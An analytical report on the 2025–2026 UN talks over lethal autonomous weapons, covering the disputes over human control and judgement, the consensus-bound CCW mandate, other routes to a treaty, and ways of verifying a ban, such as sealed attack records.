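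In 2025, Pakistan explained what it meant by judgement and control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Pakistan wanted judgement to come first because people need to know what the law requires before they can apply it. It also warned that "control" alone could suggest that a machine might control itself.

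Portugal likewise insisted that control must be inherently human. The UK answered that armed forces also need other kinds of control, such as control over the design and operation of their equipment, and that preserving human judgement was the essential point. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the next sentence made clear that people exercise control.

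Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase strongly encouraged demands for continuous supervision. In its view, people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate the system. Türkiye said that neither term created a new legal standard or required constant direct control at every phase. In the debate, Pakistan recalled a United States proposal that people carry out their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use.

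China wanted to return to the original order, with human control as a core element, but objected to naming duration and geographical scope as limits. A government can therefore defend the term "human control" while resisting rules that would make it more specific.

Greece's reading seems grammatically right, since word order matters little if the surrounding text says that people exercise the control. The dispute over wording obscured a more practical one about whether a person's judgement before launch is enough. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined that the use would comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith, regardless of what power she had over the weapon afterwards.

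Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and Finland noted that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied that the wording need not mean constant supervision, only that someone must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if the law requires one when circumstances change.

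If the drone had flown for half an hour before the army truck it was following stopped beside a school bus, the law as Norway interprets it might well require the commander to reassess the attack, and she would need a way to stop it. Under Israel's approach, the limits she set before launch might be enough.

### Measures of control

Human Rights Watch identified four kinds of measure in the summer draft: a responsible chain of command, limits on the scale of an operation, human authority over changes to targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC regarded these as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Israel wanted the wording to be that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items, and Australia would not accept an obligation to apply them in all circumstances.

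Pakistan said that if the group could not make the measures mandatory, it should at least not make them optional. Norway praised the chair's wording for making them neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity helped the negotiators, but it would leave an inspector unsure whether a missing measure was a violation.

Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit on the number of engagements, which was among the most concrete measures. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered the limit but wanted to keep the explicit wording, because requiring new authorisation after a certain number of attacks keeps the results close to what the commander intended. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Over 20 attacks without a new decision, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64%. A time limit would not necessarily prevent this, because a swarm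 could make all 20 attacks within minutes.

The clause on mission parameters was meant to stop a weapon from changing its own task, for example from attacking radars to attacking the trucks beside them. The December draft specifically mentioned changes through machine learning during operation. The United States called the clause practically and legally problematic. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law. Belgium wanted a stricter clause because "a human" who authorised a change might be someone at the manufacturer, and it asked that the clause require a person operating the system.

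Hankyoreh 21 lists this clause among the deletions. But on the last evening, before the group reconvened to finalise and adopt the report, Türkiye still referred to a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters, which it understood to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters a person had already authorised. Either the negotiators removed the clause in the final hours, or a weaker version survived that the magazine counted as a deletion. If a weaker version did survive, on Türkiye's interpretation it would still allow a weapon to select among targets in an authorised class.

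### From testing to investigation

The report also contains measures for a weapon's whole life, from development to use. Under the December draft, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and reduce both bias in data and automation bias. A separate clause provided for a review of later modifications that significantly affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the final text omits this clause, which would have covered major software updates.

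The June draft added that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons work. In September, Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions from AI and robotics, defining traceability, for example, as recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

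None of the four terms appears in the final report. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text still has a less specific requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Good test results could satisfy much of that requirement, but they would not help investigators find out why a particular munition struck a van, which was the purpose of traceability. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO made the same criticism of the final text.

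The December draft stated that people and states cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and it would have required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair adjusted the accountability clauses to reflect states' differing obligations and cut one of them to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. The adopted report keeps measures on responsibility and accountability. Even the December wording would not clearly have covered an unexpected strike that a government regarded as an honest accident.

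### What the ICRC wanted to add

In August the ICRC urged states to preserve the draft but add two of the ICRC's proposed rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC wanted a future instrument to do more than repeat humanitarian law.

The ICRC's case for the first addition covers policing as well as surrendering and wounded soldiers. A state that buys such weapons for war may later give them to its police, who must follow stricter rules. Under human rights law, police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A police officer facing a man with a knife must consider whether he will put it down, or whether she can keep her distance and wait. A weapon that fires when its sensors detect a person with a knife does so without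 this assessment. The ICRC therefore thinks using it in law enforcement is probably incompatible with human rights law.

The second addition had precedents in the rolling text. The December draft would have restricted LAWS to "military objects", a looser term than military objectives by nature. The ICRC's wording would also exclude ordinary vehicles in temporary military use, like the bus in its example. Commanders would lose some lawful targets, since armies use ordinary trucks, bridges and buildings. This military disadvantage helps to explain why states struggle to agree by consensus on a restriction that goes beyond existing law.

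### How far is this from a ban?

During the final week, Switzerland described the two-tier approach as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. On a first reading, it thought the draft of 3 September kept this structure, and the United States agreed. The final report still has both tiers, but the first tier covers only weapons and attacks that were already unlawful. The table applies the report and the alternatives to two munitions that each search an area and choose their own targets.

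| Standard | Munition that hunts tanks | Munition that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 report | Permitted if its use complies with existing law | Permitted if its use complies with existing law |
| December 2025 draft | Permitted, with limits on area, time and number of attacks | Arguably excluded, because people are not "military objects" |
| ICRC's proposal | Permitted, with restrictions | Prohibited |
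| Guterres's call | Prohibited if it lacks human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law | Prohibited on the same conditions |

The last row follows the recommendation that UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* attributes to Guterres's 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*. In the December draft, the restriction to military objects was only something states "should" adopt, so it was weaker than the ICRC's proposed ban.

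The standards differ modestly in how they apply to the tank-hunting munition. A commander could probably use it under any of the first three over a desert with few civilian vehicles. Over a town, existing law would usually prohibit this if she knew how often the munition mistakes vans for tanks. The deleted clauses would have helped most where she did not know that error rate, or where the munition could attack many times without a new decision.

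The munition that hunts people shows how much the report leaves out. Paragraph 25 would normally classify it as a LAWS, and its user would have to exercise control and judgement. But the commander could argue that she had done so by confining it to a trench, checking for civilians and limiting the operation to ten minutes. If a soldier surrendered in the ninth minute, the report would add little to existing legal arguments about whether she should have launched it. The ICRC's ban would have prohibited the launch and barred the state from developing the munition.

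Supporters of a treaty still valued the report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but it also wanted the elements to become the basis of a negotiating mandate. Russia welcomed the report but still held that existing law is enough, and it wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

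## Why is there no UN treaty yet, and what routes remain?

States have no treaty on autonomous weapons mainly because they discuss the issue in the CCW, where one objection can stop a decision, and because Russia and the United States do not want new binding rules. In November 2026 the CCW's parties endorsed the September text and gave the expert group two more years to turn it into an instrument, but they did not decide whether that instrument will be legally binding. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, though probably without the largest military powers.

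### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their 2016 review conference they set up the GGE, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles prohibit nothing and do not specify how much control people must have over the weapons.

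For years the group could discuss the subject but had no instruction to draft rules. SIPRI reports that one renewal of the group's mandate largely repeated the previous one, after delegates had settled most of it in private. The parties did not ask for elements of an instrument until 2023, and the group's chair then developed these elements through the rolling text.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. The states submitted the same statement to the parties' annual meeting that November. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, recorded that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and that delegates skipped the general debate. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft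 (Stop Killer Robots (2026)).

### What the General Assembly has asked for

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states can vote and none has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December. The table shows the committee's votes.

| Year | Resolution | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
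|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | Open consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | Completion of the CCW elements | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Draft L.37 | Negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly adopted the first three by similarly wide margins. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft more directly calls on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five states voted against it on 29 October (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel), and China abstained.

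The United States had voted for the first two resolutions even though it already opposed a treaty. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to start negotiating a binding instrument. Its change of vote does not show that its view of a treaty changed, because the later resolutions called for more and the United States had a new government by 2025.

A state could support the resolution without wanting binding rules, because an "instrument" can be a political declaration, so the 163 votes do not show that 163 governments favour a ban. Campaigners count 130 countries that have at some point supported a new treaty. During the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist. Even 98 would be a clear majority of the CCW's 128 parties,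 though some of the countries counted may not be parties.

None of the resolutions obliges any state to limit its weapons, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters. A treaty would bind only the states that consent to it. More countries voted for the October draft than belong to the CCW, but they could not start negotiations there by outvoting the opponents.

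### The proposals before the conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted the expert group to negotiate a new protocol within a year, over 25 days of meetings in 2027. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favours a treaty, described the plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (October 2026). The seven did not specify what the protocol should prohibit, but they wanted negotiators to build on the September elements.

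Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, instead proposed a two-year schedule in which negotiators would meet for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and then present a draft protocol (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots wanted the shorter deadline and called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources".

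In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed giving the experts a five-year mandate to write a non-binding document. They would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031. The United States argued that states could apply such a document at once, without waiting for ratification, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

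A voluntary document has an advantage in speed, since states can take years to ratify a treaty. But the United States gave up much of that advantage by allowing three years for the first version. Russia preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations of any kind.

### Five days in Geneva

Russia nearly stopped the conference before it reached weapons. On 12 and 13 November it withheld its consent to the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings because it wanted to restrict when observer organisations could speak. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time as an observer to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and without "politicised" remarks, and it wanted the observer session to end if any state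 complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say.

Both meetings ended without an agenda, and the same dispute disrupted the review conference when it opened on Monday 16 November (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties never adopted the conference's agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. But they discussed the mandate for autonomous weapons, partly in closed meetings. The table tracks the mandate's wording through the week (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

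| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same plan, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
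| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Most states had supported the first version, and about a dozen had wanted the one-year deadline. Late on Friday, they dropped the promise of a protocol to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations. Both phrases had disappeared by 3:30.

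Reports differ on how much responsibility the United States shares for the result. Jurist and Løvold blame both Russia and the United States, though Løvold's account of the last night mentions only Russian objections. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States had openly argued for a non-binding document, but because Russia refused first, nobody knows whether the Americans would have blocked a protocol on their own.

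The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems, because delegates who draft a text line by line are negotiating, whatever they call it. Losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious. A CCW protocol is a treaty, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have committed the experts to work on actual limits.

### What the new mandate says

日本時事新聞 reports that the final document requires the GGE to produce an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to LAWS, and how states should carry them out. The experts will also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed further.

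The group's report must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will deliver its report to their 2028 meeting.

The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States wanted. Its total of 20 days is fewer than the 25 that the seven states had requested for a single year. A ten-day programme is estimated to cost $348,700, so money was hardly the obstacle. The parties also created one full-time post in the small office that supports the convention.

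Any protocol would need consensus twice, first among the experts on their text and recommendation, and then among the parties to adopt it. If either step fails, the group may end up with a non-binding document, another extension or nothing.

### Progress or delay?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. They noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Some evidence supports their assessment. The 2023 mandate was to produce only elements of an instrument, while the new one is to produce the instrument itself within two years, with a binding protocol expressly among the options. The United States did not get its five-year timetable or a decision that the result must be voluntary.

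The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", although it thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. The campaigner Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, was harsher, calling the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Løvold argues that Russia and the United States can each still veto any move towards binding rules in the CCW.

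The critics are right about the veto. Leaving the legal form undecided helps opponents of a treaty, because they can keep things as they are by withholding the decision that supporters need. The Swiss view depends on Russia and the United States accepting by 2028 something they would not accept in November, and neither has publicly signalled that it will.

Even a binding protocol might not ban any new class of weapon. The mandate allows the experts to discuss the ICRC's proposed bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, but does not require them to include either. A protocol that only repeated the September text would restate existing duties in a new treaty.

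### The case for consensus

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that the CCW's parties once treated consensus as an aim but now treat it as a condition for doing anything. This lets a government demand major concessions in return for its agreement, as Russia did over the observers.

Governments that defend the practice argue that rules on weapons achieve little unless the countries that make the weapons accept them. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States praised the GGE because its delegations include people with military, technical and legal experience and its conclusions reflect agreement among a diverse group of states. Japan similarly said in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of all relevant states, including those with advanced technology.

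Japan's neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. Japan's ally, the United States, also voted against. If Japan joined a treaty without them, it would have to give up weapons that its neighbours could keep. The United States also feared in 2023 that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. On this view, a treaty that only willing states joined would mostly bind those with no plans to build such weapons and do little to protect anyone from the states that did plan to build them.

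That is a serious objection to leaving the CCW, but requiring consensus does not solve the problem. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, even if every party allowed its adoption. In May 2026, for example, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties belonged to the protocol on blinding lasers. The United States accepted that protocol's text in 1995 but did not join until 2009. Russia could likewise allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and not join it. Its objections prevent other states from using the CCW to make rules for themselves.

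A government may have reasons to block a treaty it would never join. Other states might cite the treaty when they criticise its weapons, and its allies might refuse to host or buy them. If enough states followed the same rule because they believed the law required it, the rule might become customary law.

The argument for consensus also weakens as time passes without a result. Waiting for the major powers makes sense if they will eventually accept a meaningful limit. If they will accept only a restatement of existing law, the other states are giving up rules among themselves without gaining any new restraint on the major powers.

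### Four routes

All four remaining routes lead to rules that bind only the states that accept them. The routes differ mainly in who can block a text from being finished.

| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate until 2028 | The CCW's parties, by consensus | Any party | States that join a protocol; nobody if the instrument is voluntary |
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority of parties can call it; adopting a protocol probably needs consensus | Probably any state taking part | States that join the protocol |
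| General Assembly mandate | UN members, by vote | No single state, unless the Assembly requires consensus | States that ratify the treaty |
| Separate treaty | The states that choose to take part | No state outside the talks | States that ratify the treaty |

**The CCW** is the route most likely to produce a text that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all accept. It also has a timetable and an agreed starting point. But the convention concerns armed conflict, so a protocol to it would be a poor place to regulate police use of autonomous weapons.

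**Article 8** lets any party propose an additional protocol on a type of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of the parties, and no fewer than 18, agree, the UN must call a conference and invite all states. There are 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and by August 66 had said they were ready to negotiate. Supporters might therefore be able to secure a conference despite Russian and American objections, but a state that is ready to negotiate in the expert group may not want to force a conference on its allies.

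The difficulty would come when the conference tried to adopt a protocol. Article 8 requires it to do so "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents would argue that a protocol needs consensus too. Supporters could reply that the article does not use the word "consensus" and that a new conference can set its own rules of procedure. If supporters lost that argument, negotiations would have started sooner, but any state could still block the protocol.

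**The General Assembly** could set up negotiations by majority vote and let the negotiators make decisions by vote too. It has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States are not parties.

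The Assembly also gave the mandate for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The content of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably determine which precedent it follows. States with large armed forces could more easily accept limits on targets, time and area than a complete ban.

A UN General Assembly process would include the UN members outside the CCW, which can attend CCW meetings only as observers. It could also cover more subjects. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and raised their possible spread to armed groups. The sponsors would have to persuade many of the 163 states to go further than they did in October, when they asked only for negotiations in the CCW.

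**A separate treaty** would not need a UN mandate. In October 1996, after the CCW had agreed only to restrict anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and governments signed the treaty 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, after a CCW review conference had failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted a convention 15 months later. Both treaties took less time to negotiate than the GGE now has to write an instrument of unknown status. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

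Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries in November to prepare such a parallel process. A government willing to lead it would have to fund and host conferences and withstand pressure from its allies. A few ratifications from countries that make and export these weapons would probably change more than twenty from states with no drone industry.

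States could attend the GGE in 2027 while preparing a treaty elsewhere. This might give opponents of a treaty less reason to seek a weak result in the CCW, since they could no longer block rules altogether. But Russia or the United States could also use the outside talks as a reason to stop cooperating in Geneva. A convenient time for supporters to decide would be after the GGE's second session ends on 3 September 2027, a few weeks before the First Committee begins its autumn meetings, where any UN member could propose a mandate that does not depend on consensus.

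## Could a ban on autonomous weapons be kept and checked?

Nobody can reliably confirm in advance that a drone cannot choose its own targets, because a software update may be enough to add that ability. Inspectors could check some attacks afterwards if states agreed to keep tamper-proof records. But earlier weapons bans suggest that compliance depends less on inspections than on how much states want the weapon, and the war in Ukraine has made autonomy more attractive.

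### What armies gain from autonomy

Drone attacks in Ukraine have become far more successful with software that keeps a drone on its marked target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that about 10 to 20% of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. Units that previously needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target can often do it with one or two. In Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian manufacturer said the success rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results from one brigade. Both estimates rely largely on people who make or use the drones, so they may be optimistic.

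Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in all. One analyst told Breaking Defense that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. By July 2026, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought AI-guided drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres had begun to shift the initiative in Ukraine's favour.

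Most of this gain would survive a ban on autonomous weapons, because a person still marks the target. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can stay in control until impact, although the cable limits their range. They now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

A shortage of soldiers is a stronger reason to let software choose targets. Russia has roughly three times Ukraine's manpower, and *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit in which one operator runs a raid by five drones. If all five reach their targets within the same minute, the operator has 12 seconds for each. An army that let its drones choose targets could launch all of them, however few pilots it had trained.

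Speed matters most in defence. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95% of the work of intercepting an enemy drone, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator still picks the target, but as the other side automates, the pressure to automate that step grows too. The physicist Jürgen Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that a force waiting for human decisions could lose its weapons before it fired them.

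Russia seems to have gone further than target-following. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall at Zaporizhzhia, near the petrol station it was heading for, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe its operators programmed only the approximate destination and software chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The software could recognise propane tanks, among other things. If the investigators are right, this was an autonomous weapon, though it targeted objects rather than people.

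In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russia and Ukraine were adding only limited AI functions to their drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that by December 2026 some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100.

### Why an inspection proves so little

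Suppose inspectors visit a base that stores 500 drones. Each has a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and software that can recognise a truck and follow it once a pilot has marked it. A programmer could make the drones autonomous by adding little more than an instruction to attack the first truck they recognise, and the inspectors would see no physical difference.

Inspectors could ask to read the software, but the army would probably refuse, since the code would show an enemy what the drone recognises and how to fool it. Even if the army agreed, the inspectors would learn only about the version installed that day, and technicians could load another one after the inspectors left.

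Inspecting the site of a strike also reveals little about whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The damage is the same in both cases, and the explosion may destroy the drone's memory. This is partly why nobody has established what the Kargu-2 drones did in Libya.

Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than autonomous ones because inspectors can measure something physical. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives this example and finds no equivalent for AI, because research on the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet provide conclusive evidence of how a system will behave.

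Governments might also monitor the data centres where companies train large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out ways to do this, but acknowledges that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. Ukrainian companies already train small models that run on cheap chips, using small datasets, so monitoring large data centres would probably miss these models.

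### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed a way around this problem for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that nobody can prove a weapon has no autonomous mode. They would instead require states to be able to show, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. The scheme has five steps:

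1. The control station records the video the operator saw, her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. Software calculates a hash of the recording. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time. A second box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the hash from the control station.
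4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the recordings of certain attacks, recalculate the hashes and compare them.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the box stored its hash. The two times should also show that the operator's command came before the shot.

In his 2024 article, Altmann suggests choosing attacks to check at random or when something looks suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Random checks can detect even rare violations. If 1% of the recorded attacks had no genuine human command, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

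But an army that meant to cheat would use drones it had never registered. Inspectors would then have to find the strikes that had no recording, and they could not check every explosion in a war like the one between Russia and Ukraine, in which Ukraine alone built an average of more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024. They might still catch the army if someone captured a drone without a glass box.

Drones that destroy themselves are also hard to check because no box survives for inspectors to collect. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station before impact. If jamming cut the link, the record could still show that the operator had marked an army truck, but not whether the drone hit that truck or a farmer's truck nearby. Altmann says the rules for these weapons and the possible ways of cheating need more study.

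The recordings would also show how long the operator looked before approving a strike. They could reveal the three-second approvals that a rule requiring only human approval allows, but they could not prove that an operator who looked for a minute had thought about what she saw.

Armies would have to disclose some secrets. A recording shows what the sensors can see and how the crew works, so Altmann would let states wait months before handing it over. The hashes don't reveal what the recordings contain, but anyone who stole the list of hashes would learn how many attacks there had been and when. That may be more useful to an enemy than Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge.

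A newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), relies on similar techniques. Armed forces would register each autonomous system and the state of its AI model, and tie the weapon's legal review to that registered state. An officer would sign the mission plan cryptographically, and the hardware would enforce the plan's limits even when the system was out of contact. This could stop an army from quietly using software that its lawyers had not reviewed. It would reassure an enemy much less, because the enemy would have to trust the other side's registry and chips. The proposal illustrates the idea with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

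### Visible limits and wreckage

A treaty could also restrict features that inspectors can see or measure. Altmann notes that a ban on all armed drones and robots would be the easiest to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up.

A cap on range or flight time would be less drastic. A drone that can fly for only 20 minutes cannot search a district for hours, whatever its software. But soldiers could fit a larger battery after an inspection. CSIS describes how Ukrainian units swap parts to turn the same small drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay. The cap would also ban long-range drones that people pilot, so armies would resist it.

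Investigators can learn more from a weapon that fails to explode. In the Zaporizhzhia case, they recovered flight images from several Russian drones whose data was not encrypted, and worked out which types of target the software had been trained to recognise. Russia can prevent this next time by encrypting the data, as Ukraine already does with its own drone software. Tracing the parts is also unlikely to help much. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the drone's Nvidia computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

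| Method | What it could detect | Secrets at risk | What a state could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Recorded attacks without a human command; altered recordings; very quick approvals | Sensor video and crew methods, after a delay; number and timing of attacks | Attacks by unregistered drones |
| Limits on range or flight time | Weapons built to search for hours | Performance of the drones | Autonomous software in short-range drones; parts swapped later |
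| Inquiry after an incident | Types of target in the software | Few, unless the owner has to help decode the data | Encrypted or destroyed data |

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, inspections and ordinary intelligence would together make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. They had argued earlier, in 2013, that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. That argument is weaker now. An army can test most of the software openly as a lawful aid to pilots, and one Ukrainian analyst thinks Russia is using its daytime raids on Kyiv to calibrate AI guidance.

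### How three earlier bans have fared

The table compares autonomous weapons with three kinds of weapon that states have already banned. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Weapon and treaty | Military value | Ease of detection | Stigma | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | Moderate, through eye injuries | Strong | Good, without inspections |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate, and higher for states that fear invasion | High once laid, lower in storage | Strong, but weaker near Russia | Mostly good among members, until five left |
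| Chemical weapons (1993) | Low against protected troops, higher against civilians | Fairly high, through samples and site visits | Very strong | Mostly good, with serious violations |
| Autonomous weapons (no treaty) | High and rising | Low | Moderate, and stronger if they target people | — |

The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, but states have respected it. They gave up little, because it bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people.

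The chemical weapons treaty has the most thorough checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists visits to declared sites, surprise inspections at a member's request, chemical sampling, and audits of trade records. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine. They were able to establish this partly because these chemicals leave traces in soil and in victims' bodies, whereas a choice made by software leaves no such traces.

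The mine ban is the most worrying precedent. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing member is at war.

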